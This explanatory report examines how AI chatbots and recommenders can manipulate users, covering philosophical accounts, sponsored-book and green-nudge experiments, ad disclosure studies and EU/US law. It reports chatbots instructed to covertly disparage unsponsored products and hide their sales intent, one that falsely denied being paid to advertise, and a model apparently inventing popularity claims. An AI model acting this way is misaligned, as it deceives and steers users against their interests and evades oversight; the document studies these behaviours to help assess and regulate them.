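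In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer's own standards determine how much attention a hinge deserves, which is why Micha Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. The account sensibly implies that a salesman who mistakenly believes his headphones are the best on the market is misinforming his customers, not manipulating them.

Judging people by their own standards gives a worse result in the New York case, where the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty. Under this standard he isn't manipulating her, because he considers her guilt fitting. A company founder convinced that everybody needs his product could excuse almost any sales tactic in the same way. Some philosophers therefore prefer an objective standard, but then the honest salesman may again count as a manipulator, and somebody has to decide how much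 guilt is right. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the faulty belief or feeling must typically be against the person's own interest, so a good deal of well-meant trickery would not count as manipulation.

Pressure is another difficulty, because a parent can give in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone without any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle's 2025 revision covers this case by treating manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake, and counting it as a mistake when people act against their own better judgement. It is still disputed whether nagging works this way. The question has some practical importance, because a chatbot can repeat an offer for as long as the conversation lasts.

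### Influence chosen only because it works

Klenk's own account starts from what the manipulator leaves out. Someone acts manipulatively, on his 2021 definition, if two things are true:

- They want a person to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring it about.
- They disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons for doing it.

Klenk first called this "carelessness" and later switched to "indifference". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he explains that "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. They often take great care to find a method that works, but they don't choose it for its power to show people their reasons.

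This covers the open guilt trip and Zaire's ads, and it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Klenk discusses YouTube's "watch next" feature, whose function is to hold people's attention. If an extremist video does that best, the system offers it, and no step in the process checks whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

The account is so broad that some good advice counts as manipulation. Suppose a shop tests two texts for a pair of headphones, one with a countdown clock and one explaining how long the battery lasts, and keeps whichever sells more. Keeping the countdown would clearly be manipulative. But if the battery text sells more, the shop is still acting manipulatively under this account, because it chose the text only for its sales, even though an honest adviser might have written exactly the same thing.

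Klenk accepts results of this kind. He thinks a politician manipulates voters if she gives them sound arguments only because such arguments happen to win votes. He doesn't conclude that manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, and he suspects this is often permissible. He also admits that the account could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

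Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that even showing people what influenced an algorithm's output can manipulate them, and that indifference explains why. For example, a shop might add a truthful "how we chose this" box only because the box raises sales.

Klenk's test seems too harsh for judging a single text, but it is more useful for judging how a company chooses its texts. The shop that ran the battery text was lucky, and next month the same procedure may lead it to pick the countdown. Klenk suggests comparing the chosen method with the one somebody would have picked to reveal reasons. An assessor with access to the test results can do roughly that by checking whether the shop kept the text that sold best or the one that best helped buyers predict what they would like.

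### What people would reject on reflection

Another approach uses the person's own judgement as the standard. Susser and colleagues hold that people act autonomously when they act for reasons they recognise and could endorse on reflection, even if they never do reflect. Under a related test that the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and contrary to the person's presumed will.

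This approach allows for differences between people. Someone who asks an app to push them to learn more mathematics has agreed to its reminders, which might infuriate someone who hasn't. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change.

People's answers before and after being influenced can conflict, though. Suppose a chatbot persuades Maya that only careless people buy cheap headphones. She may now be glad that it told her, but her approval is partly a result of the persuasion. If she would have refused this influence beforehand, somebody has to decide which of her two judgments should count.

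Approval doesn't always remove the objection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She might well be grateful, but it still seems that the friend should have used an honest method if one was available.

An assessor also cannot infer a loss of autonomy from manipulation alone. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether an online technology reduces autonomy. How people react when they later learn of an influence is one kind of evidence, though it has the problems of resentment and pride described earlier.

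### How a system without intentions could manipulate

Most of these accounts were written to describe manipulation by people, who have aims and can hide them. A recommender may have nothing like a human intention. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and ask how to measure each.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises the score it is trained to maximise. In an invented example, a recommender gets one point per click, and Maya, who likes many kinds of film, clicks on 5 of every 10 it shows her. If it showed her only thrillers, she would click on 4 of the first 10, but her taste would narrow and she would then click on 8 of every 10.

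| Recommendations counted | Points if it leaves her taste alone | Points if it narrows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 4 + 72 = 76 |

A system scored on only the next 10 recommendations has no incentive to change Maya's taste, while one scored on the next 100 does. Researchers can draw this as a diagram with arrows from the recommendation to Maya's taste and from her taste to later clicks. If a path from the system's action to its score runs through a person, the system has an incentive to influence that person. Training may still fail to find a strategy that raises the score by influencing people, so an incentive isn't proof that the system acts on it.

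Carroll and colleagues define intent without making any claim about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change what the action achieves and see whether the system adapts. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment came close to this test, because software picked the sponsored book at random. The doubts the model generated were mostly about whichever books were not sponsored, so they depended on the sales goal and not only on the books.

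In that case the researchers had told the model to sell, but a model can also pick up manipulative habits that nobody asked for. The text it learns from contains plenty of manipulation, including in novels. Many developers then train models on people's approval, and raters may approve of an answer because it sounds authoritative, even when it is wrong. The model could therefore learn to sound authoritative without anyone intending it to mislead.

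Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the systems they build. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that, instead of the machine's intention, we could consider the designer's intention or whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Under the second standard, a company that learns its assistant frightens people away from rival products, but keeps it running, can't defend itself by saying it never told the assistant to do that.

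None of the four criteria works as a definition alone. A system with no incentive to manipulate someone could still do so by chance, for example before its training has begun. Leaving out intent would condemn a system for one random experiment it never repeats. Judging harm requires a view of what would have been better for the person, which is often a political question. Banning all intentional influence would also ban a tutoring program that arranges exercises so that students learn faster.

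Carroll and colleagues do think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Zaire's case is a problem for this view too. She knows about the baby ads and doesn't welcome them, but it would be odd to say they coerce her, since she is free to ignore them.

### The case for persuasive recommenders

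Defenders of persuasive design point out that a recommender can't avoid influencing people, because something has to come first in the list and any description leaves something out. They conclude that the influence may as well be helpful. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made this argument for nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or changing prices much. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients seem more likely to accept it when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

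The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't make it acceptable for him to deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door so that the rival arrives late for the interview.

This is a good answer to an operator who says that all text persuades. But the operator is right that some influence is unavoidable, so a recommender that changes what people choose is not wrong for that reason alone.

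Persuasion can also help users. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, treat recommenders as tools that help people make choices they will ultimately be satisfied with. A tourist who needs a French dictionary for her phone may not know what a good one contains. A recommender that tells her to look for at least 30,000 entries helps her by changing what she wants. Jameson and colleagues also describe following other people as one of six normal ways to choose, since ratings sum up experience that nobody has time to gather alone.

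An appeal to emotion isn't by itself manipulative either. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative, even though they may give a smoker no new facts. A vivid sales text can likewise help someone find a film they love and would otherwise have missed.

Jameson and colleagues distinguish their goal from that of designers who want people to accept a recommendation, such as for healthier food or a particular company's products. They note that these designers are likely to want bias, such as making recommendations seem better founded than they are. An operator that defends itself by appealing to customer satisfaction should therefore be able to show that customers ended up satisfied, not just that many accepted the recommendations.

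### Five cases

The table applies the four accounts to five texts, and assumes that every statement in the first four is true.

| Text | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Indifference to reasons | Rejection on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced list of pros and cons | No | No | Only if the operator chose it just because it sells | Unlikely |
| "87% of buyers gave this 4 or 5 stars" | Probably not, unless it works on people unnoticed | Only if the writer thinks popularity is a poor reason here | Only if the operator chose it just because it sells | Depends on the reader |
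| A chatbot that secretly raises doubts only about unsponsored items | Yes | Yes, if it aims to make the rivals seem worse than they are | Yes | Probably |
| The same chatbot with a clear "sponsored" label | Depends on whether people can also see the tactic | Same as without the label | Yes | Depends on what people came for |
| A text that promotes greener products | Depends on whether the aim is open | Depends on whether the claims and emphasis are fair | Yes, if the operator chose the wording only for its effect | Depends on the reader's values |

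The accounts disagree about the balanced list only when the operator has an odd motive. Suppose a film service adopts lists of pros and cons only because they help it get people to watch unpopular films. This is manipulative on Klenk's account but not on the other three. Those depend mainly on what happens to the reader, who openly gets relevant facts on both sides. Few people would want a regulator to spend time on this case.

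The disagreement about popularity is more serious. Susser and colleagues list the bandwagon effect among the weaknesses that manipulators exploit, while Jameson and colleagues see following others as a sensible way to use their experience. Both can be right about different readers. Gai and Klesse's experiments suggested that many people do treat statements about popularity as evidence. An 87% satisfaction rate is good evidence about a kettle, but weaker evidence about a novel whose fans all love a genre that the reader can't stand.

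The chatbot that secretly runs down rival products can count as manipulative under all the accounts, but each account relies on different facts. If the four other books really are poor matches, its warnings are fair, and the complaint that it creates faulty beliefs is weaker. But it still has a hidden sales goal, and it is still indifferent to whether its warnings are accurate, since it would have criticized four good matches too. An assessor can check this by changing the sponsor and repeating the same request.

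The accounts differ most clearly over the effect of a label. With a label, people can see who is paying, so less is hidden. But Susser and colleagues argue that a notice alone isn't enough to neutralise manipulation, because people also have to understand which strategy someone is using on them and why. A reader can't learn from the word "Sponsored" that the chatbot will look for flaws in everything else. On the accounts of Noggle and Klenk, the label changes little, because the chatbot still directs attention unfairly and still chooses which doubts to raise based on their effect on sales.

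People's expectations matter too. Customers don't expect a salesman in a Sony shop to be fair to Bose, and they might accept the same bias from a chatbot that plainly belongs to Sony. Someone who asks a general assistant for advice expects it to be fair. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition, but that certain features make an influence more manipulative. One is how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. This seems to explain why the same words can be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

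### Promoting greener products

A recent experiment tested the last case, whose aim many people share. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. People first stated and ranked what they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. The system then showed them four items that matched their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four had a green attribute, either a packaging claim (for coffee) or an environmental certificate (for hotels).

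Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sentences about each item. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, which differed in their descriptions of the two greener items.

| Version | What it added about a greener coffee | Chose a greener item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | It uses recycled packaging | 54% |
| Framing | Choosing it reduces landfill waste and supports a cleaner future | 69% |
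| Social norm | Other customers have widely chosen it for its packaging | 67% |

Framing raised the share of greener choices by 15 percentage points over plain disclosure (approximate 95% interval 3 to 27), and the social norm raised it by 13 (1 to 25). The effects did not differ detectably between coffee and hotels. Halimeh and colleagues report that the two techniques roughly doubled the odds of a greener choice compared with the first version. This is correct but easy to misread, because the odds went from 51:49 to about 69:31, while the share rose by about a third.

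They also conclude that plain disclosure doesn't change choices. The data are less clear, since the 3-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points. All three versions that mentioned the environment also showed a green badge beside the greener items. In a pilot, text without a badge had a much weaker effect, so the figures measure the wording's effect when shown with a badge.

More importantly for the ethics, all four items suited people about equally well on the features they had ranked highest, and the researchers hid real brands, prices and customer ratings. The result shows that wording can tip a choice between nearly tied options, but not that it would make people give up the pool they wanted for a hotel with a certificate. It therefore isn't an example of moving people away from their own ranking.

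The researchers checked the texts' environmental claims, but not the social-norm version's claims about other guests. A language model judged that 99.2% of the environmental claims matched the item's verified attribute, and two people confirmed a sample of its judgements. But the social-norm texts also said that "many guests booking in this area" had chosen the hotel for its certificate. The instructions asked the model writing the texts to describe what similar customers "actually did", but the published prompt gave it no data about other customers, so it apparently had to make the popularity up. This differs from the true statement about popularity in the table, and the 67% may partly measure the effect of invented popularity.

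The framing texts are easier to defend, because explaining what a certificate means may help people. But one text said that a hotel's certification was "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which exaggerates what a hotel booking can do. On Noggle's account, whether this was manipulation depends on whether the writer thought the emphasis was fair. On Klenk's, the wording is suspect because it was meant to change behaviour, but an operator who also chose it to help people understand the certificate would have a defence.

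Halimeh and colleagues argue that the texts preserve autonomy because they leave all the options available. That answers a charge of coercion, but under all four accounts of manipulation, people can be manipulated while keeping every option. The researchers also warn that the same techniques could covertly steer people against their interests, and they call for openness about persuasive intent. They left sustainability out of their study's introduction to avoid influencing the choices. This is reasonable in an experiment but would be harder to justify in a shop.

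### Does a good aim excuse it?

Suppose Maya would enjoy one coffee €2 more than another, but the second coffee's packaging does 10 cents less environmental damage to everyone else. A text that persuades her to choose the second coffee does more harm than good. If she likes the two equally, she loses almost nothing by following the text. If she cares about waste but hadn't noticed the packaging, the text helps her get what she wanted.

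The usual defence of nudges is that they help the people they steer, for instance to save for retirement. Recyclable packaging mostly helps other people. An operator can still defend the text by pointing to that benefit, but can't claim that the text helps Maya with her own choice unless she cares about the benefit. In the experiment, people with stronger environmental values were more likely to choose the greener items, but the wording still had an effect after the researchers controlled for those values.

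Susser and colleagues think that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, whatever the outcome, because it interferes with how people make decisions. They allow that a large benefit, such as saving someone's life, can outweigh this harm, but they expect such cases to be rare. Many philosophers agree that manipulation for a good end can be justified on balance. But if the good end only outweighs the wrong without removing it, there is still a reason to use an honest method when one would work.

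A coffee shop could honestly ask customers whether they want environmental impact to count and rank products accordingly, or state how much waste the packaging saves. Plain disclosure barely worked in the experiment, although people in that group noticed the environmental content about as much as those who read the more persuasive texts. They may not have understood why it mattered, in which case a better explanation would help. But they may have understood and not cared very much, in which case stronger wording would bypass their preference.

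The experiment can't separate these possibilities. A follow-up could give one group the framing text and another the same facts in neutral language, then tell everyone what the text was for and ask whether they wanted to change their choice. It should also include items that people had clearly ranked lower, because steering people towards those, even with a good aim, is much harder to justify than steering them between items they ranked almost equally.

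### What evidence can settle

An assessor can turn much of this dispute into questions with factual answers. Each leaves a moral question behind.

| What an assessor can find out | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Did readers know who was paying and what the text was meant to do? | How much must people know before an influence counts as open? |
| Do the doubts move to other products when the sponsor changes? | Does this kind of adviser owe rival products fair treatment? |
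| Did the operator choose the text because it sold well or because it informed people? | Is indifference to people's reasons wrong if they come out ahead? |
| Do people endorse the influence before it happens, and after a full account of it? | Which answer counts if they differ? |
| How many people gave up an option they had ranked higher, and what did they lose? | How large a loss can a good aim justify, and who decides that the aim is good? |

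Assessors should write down the answers in the second column before looking at the data. Otherwise, an assessor who dislikes a company can always find an account of manipulation that fits its text, and the company can usually find one that doesn't.

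## Whether users notice, and what protects them

One of the main accounts of manipulation treats hidden influence as a criterion. Hidden influence is also a practical problem, because labels, warnings and much of advertising law rely on people to discount a sales pitch, or shop elsewhere, once they know who is paying.

### How many people noticed the selling

In the e-book experiment, after people had picked a book, Salvi and colleagues asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes went through a list of all the books they had seen and ticked the ones that seemed to get special treatment. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked one sponsored book and one ordinary book scored 50%. Everyone who reported no bias scored zero.

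| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Average score of those who reported bias | Average score of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

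The score in the last column is roughly the product of the two columns before it. In the chat-persuasion group, 22.3% × 80.1% gives 17.9%. The score is low because few people reported bias, even though those who did usually ticked the right books.

Some reports of bias had little to do with the sponsored books. In the search group, people who reported bias picked out sponsored books hardly more often than the 20% expected from random ticking. If general suspicion also explains some of the reports in the chat-persuasion group, fewer than 22.3% noticed the selling. If those who noticed it ticked only sponsored books and the others guessed, the share was about 17%.

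The scores could also understate how much people noticed. A reader who saw the chatbot strongly praise one novel might have thought it was recommending the best match, and wouldn't have called that bias. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three people in the labelled group failed to identify the promoted books, but most of these people had reported no bias and so never saw the list. A better survey would tell everyone that one book in five was promoted and ask them to guess which.

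Many people accepted the advice without objecting, whatever they noticed. In the chat-persuasion group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% chose a sponsored book and reported no bias. Some of them would have chosen a sponsored book without the persuasion.

### Advertisements inside the answers

People in the book experiment at least knew they were shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put advertisements into a chatbot that people used for tasks other than shopping, such as planning meals or writing a cover letter.

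The researchers recruited 179 people in the US, who believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Each person used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and the rest saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. The software identified the topic of the conversation, picked a related product at random from a list of ten, and prompted the model to work it into the answer. It also estimated the user's interests and personality from their messages to tailor the pitch. The chatbot mentioned products nearly eight times per conversation on average.

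In the four groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. One person assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references.

In *Ads That Talk Back*, a study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, about half of the 58 people who had a "Sponsored" link overlooked it. A slide presentation of the study gives the share who noticed it as 51.7%. Published counts of how many people clicked on it range from two to four.

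More people, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the ads, and some told it to leave them out. Asking seems a natural way to learn about sponsorship, but it works only if the chatbot answers truthfully. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. An assessor should ask the same question of any assistant they test.

People rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when its responses contained unlabelled ads than when they contained no ads, and labelling the ads lowered those ratings. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. But if a clear label does reduce users' goodwill, the operator has a reason to make it easy to miss.

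Tang and colleagues measured what people noticed and thought, not what they bought. Their study is also weak evidence against labels in general, because they tested one small link and weren't trying to find the best design.

### A warning and a label

In February 2026, Salvi and colleagues tested a much more prominent disclosure in a second study with 803 people. They warned 400 people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. They still instructed the chatbot to sell those books as hard as it could. The other 403 people saw no warning or label, and used a chatbot that had been told to hide what it was doing.

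The chatbot with hidden intent influenced choices less than the one that sold openly, but it was harder to notice. Its users chose sponsored books 13.8 points more often than the chat-placement group, compared with 34.4 points for the open seller. Of its users, 14.6% reported bias, which was not clearly different from the 10.7% in the chat-placement group. It used 29 more words to describe a sponsored book than other books, while the open seller used 67 more. An operator worried about exposure might well prefer the hidden version, and an assessor who waits for complaints would probably miss it.

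With the labels and the warning, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. The drop was not statistically significant, so chance could easily produce a difference this large even if the disclosure did nothing. The 95% interval, adjusted for the ten comparisons between groups, runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The disclosure might therefore have undone almost half of the 34.4-point effect of the selling, or none of it.

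The experiment was too small to settle this, because the researchers had planned it to detect differences of about 10 points. If the true drop is 5.7 points and the standard error is 3.5, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 37% of the time, or about 14% of the time after the adjustment.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one. Participants were randomly assigned within each study but not between the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The warning and the labels also appeared together, so nobody can tell which of them caused any effect.

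The evidence is firmer that disclosure left most of the shift in place. People who had the warning and the labels chose sponsored books 28.6 percentage points more often than the chat-placement group (interval 19.5 to 37.8).

One possible explanation is that most people don't take in the disclosure, but it works on those who do. Disclosure raised the share of people reporting bias by 17.6 points. If those extra people had chosen sponsored books as rarely as the chat-placement group, sponsored choices would have fallen by 17.6% of 34.4 points, or about 6 points, which is close to the observed drop. But the interval is so wide that many other explanations also fit, including one in which people noticed the selling and followed the advice anyway.

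### What a label leaves out

Even a shopper who reads the label and reacts sensibly can end up with the wrong product. Suppose Maya is choosing between two pairs of headphones and would give them these ratings out of 5.

| | Sponsored pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| After fair descriptions | 3.5 | 4 |
| After the chatbot's descriptions | 4.5 | 3 |
| After she sees the label and discounts the praise | 3.5 | 3 |

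Maya discounts the praise by exactly the right amount, but she still buys the pair she would have liked less. The label gave her reason to distrust the glowing description of one pair, but not the flat description of the other.

The two sales techniques most closely linked to success in the book experiment, caveats and flat descriptions, both made the unlabelled books look worse. The models used nearly the same techniques when there were labels. Sometimes they also made the label part of the sales pitch by presenting sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant.

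Disclosure also had no measurable benefit in the case of the bank's chatbot, although investors didn't learn which fund paid the bonus. A fuller notice would describe the tactic, such as "A publisher pays us to sell this book, and our assistant has instructions to make it look better than the other four." To test it, an experimenter could randomly show people this notice, an ordinary label or nothing, and record which book they choose.

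### Protections that don't rely on noticing

Other protections change the text or the system, so that less depends on how alert people are. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Protection | Tested on people? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and a warning | Yes | They may reduce the shift but leave most of it |
| Rating displays that reduce anchoring | Yes, in the laboratory | Some displays work better than others |
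| Balanced pros and cons | Partly | One-sided praise shifts choices compared with a balanced list |
| Separating recommendations from sales aims | Indirectly | A model told to ignore sponsorship caused little or no shift |
| Audits of instructions and transcripts | Not as a protection for shoppers | Researchers can find the slant in transcripts |
| Automatic detection of slanted text | Not as a protection for shoppers | Models mostly agree with human coders |

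Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) tested whether changing how ratings are displayed could reduce anchoring. Their laboratory work suggests that the form of a predicted rating, such as a number or a graphic, affects how much it shifts people's own ratings. This is useful for sites that show predicted ratings, but a persuasive paragraph may contain no number to redesign.

Balanced lists of pros and cons deal with the text itself. The film experiment by Balog and colleagues showed what one-sided praise can do, but it didn't test whether balance protects people from a chatbot with a sales goal. An operator could also satisfy a rule requiring equal numbers of pros and cons while keeping the slant, for example by listing "the box is rather large" as the sponsored headphones' only weakness and "the hinge can break" as the rival's.

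Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the recommendation from commercial aims, though they didn't test this as a safeguard. The closest they came was their chat-placement group, whose model was instructed to ignore sponsorship. That group chose sponsored books far less often than the chat-persuasion group, which makes separation look more promising than labels. But separation protects people only if it is real and extends to the questions the assistant asks.

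Outsiders therefore need a way to check. An auditor could start with the operator's instructions, which were explicit enough in this experiment to settle the question. But a company could avoid leaving such evidence by training the preference into the model, so an auditor should also read conversations.

A customer who reads that a novel "takes a while to get going" can't tell whether the chatbot would have said the same about a sponsored book, but an auditor with many transcripts can compare how often it uses caveats for sponsored and other books. Even the chatbot with hidden intent used them 38 percentage points less often for sponsored books. Roughly 50 conversations would be enough to measure that gap to within about 20 points, so an audit could probably expose a chatbot that 85% of its users didn't report as biased. The auditor would also have to change the sponsor, in case the sponsored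 products simply deserve fewer caveats.

Software can do much of the work of identifying sales techniques in these conversations. The language models that labelled the techniques agreed well with two human researchers, with an average F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). Agreement was among the lowest for flat descriptions, at 0.80, and the humans also agreed with each other least about those. This weakness matters because flat descriptions are linked to successful selling. It is also unclear whether shoppers would benefit from an automatic warning, or whether real users would benefit from the defence that rewords requests to an altered model, since its reported success comes from simulated users.

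### One case under five sets of rules

Suppose a shop takes payment to have its chatbot promote a pair of headphones. The chatbot makes no false statements, but it describes the sponsored pair warmly and at length, gives each rival one flat sentence, and mentions real but minor flaws only in the rivals. The table shows how the main EU and US rules would probably apply as of December 2026, though courts and regulators could disagree with some of these readings.

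| Rules | If the chatbot hides the sponsorship | If it labels the sponsorship clearly |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold | The same, though harder to prove |
| EU Digital Services Act, for online platforms | Breaks the duty to label advertising | Probably complies |
| EU unfair-practices law | Very probably unlawful | Unlawful if the presentation as a whole misleads people |
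| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law; would probably be unlawful | Not yet law; would depend on what counts as manipulation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Probably deceptive | Deceptive if the overall impression misleads people |

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

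A regulator could prove that customers' decisions changed with an experiment like the one on e-books, and could use the operator's instructions to show the purpose. Harm is the main obstacle, because a customer who ends up with slightly worse headphones has lost perhaps €20. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator might argue that small losses to a million customers add up, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. A chatbot that talked people into a bad pension would be a much easier case.

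The Act's preamble adds that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Whether the headphones chatbot breaks the AI Act may therefore depend partly on whether it follows consumer law.

### Platforms and their recommenders

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interface design, but only on online platforms, which store information that users provide and spread it to the public. A marketplace's own shopping assistant could fall under the ban, while a stand-alone chatbot that answers one person in private may not. The law firm Hogan Lovells takes a similar view of AI agents, which it says EU digital rules only partly cover.

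The ban also leaves out practices that unfair-practices or data protection law already covers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It therefore probably doesn't apply to most sales talk aimed at consumers. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen), cites the scope of Article 25 as an example of unclear law and argues that better enforcement can't make up for unclear rules.

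Other articles require platforms to label advertisements, show who paid for them and explain in their terms of service the main factors their recommender uses. A shop could do all of this and still keep its flat descriptions of rivals. Customers would learn that payment affects the ranking, but they wouldn't know it also affects the arguments the shop makes for each product.

### True statements that mislead

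The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which EU countries apply through national law, fits the headphones case better. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal that would replace the directive, describes it as a general safety net. The directive covers misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices by any trader targeting EU consumers, wherever it is based.

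Under the directive, the shop can't defend itself just by showing that every sentence was true, because factually correct information can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change what they buy. Hidden sponsorship is a simpler case, because traders must make their commercial intent clear when the context doesn't, and paid placement in search results without clear disclosure is unfair in all circumstances.

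If the label is clear, a regulator has to show that the comparison as a whole deceives people. It could get evidence by studying a change of sponsor with a comparison group. The shop could reply that customers expect a seller to favour some products, but that argument is less convincing if it presents its chatbot as a neutral adviser.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. The proposal would keep the existing rules on misleading practices and add a general ban on running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just to platforms. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide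 annual turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

The new ban would remove any doubt about whether a stand-alone shopping chatbot is a platform, but it would leave open the harder question of whether flat descriptions of rival products count as manipulation. A list of practices that are always unfair would help with the clearest cases. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the list has 62 entries, ten of them about deceptive design. His examples include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Neither would cover a chatbot that only describes rival products flatly.

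The proposal also contains rules for automated systems that can make contracts for consumers. These would apply even if the consumer approves each purchase, so they might cover an assistant that finds and orders headphones, but not one that only gives advice. Consumers would have to choose how much the system may do without asking them, and could change that choice at any time. The proposal also includes a duty to provide information, meant to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents". This concern is close to the problem here, but as with labels, information may not be enough to correct a slanted argument.

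Influencers would have to label each advertising message with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Tang and colleagues think chatbots with ads resemble influencers more than traditional online advertising. But the proposed definition of an influencer covers traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment, which doesn't obviously describe a shop's AI assistant.

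Academics have welcomed parts of the proposal, with reservations. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, see it as an important response to changing digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect people well when they use AI agents.

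### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices, including those that involve chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

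Under the FTC's 2015 policy on advertising formats, an advertisement can be deceptive because it looks like independent advice, even if everything it says about the product is true. A chatbot that hides its sponsor could be deceptive in this way. If the chatbot clearly labels its sponsorship, the FTC would have to show that people still thought its product comparison was fair. Asking people only whether they noticed "bias" would provide poor evidence of this. It would be better to ask whether they thought the chatbot had described all the products by the same standard.

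A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. The FTC then has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the modest loss per customer is less of an obstacle than under the AI Act. The shop could argue that customers can avoid the loss by reading independent reviews. The low detection rates are evidence against that argument, because people who think they have just read a fair comparison have little reason to look for another.
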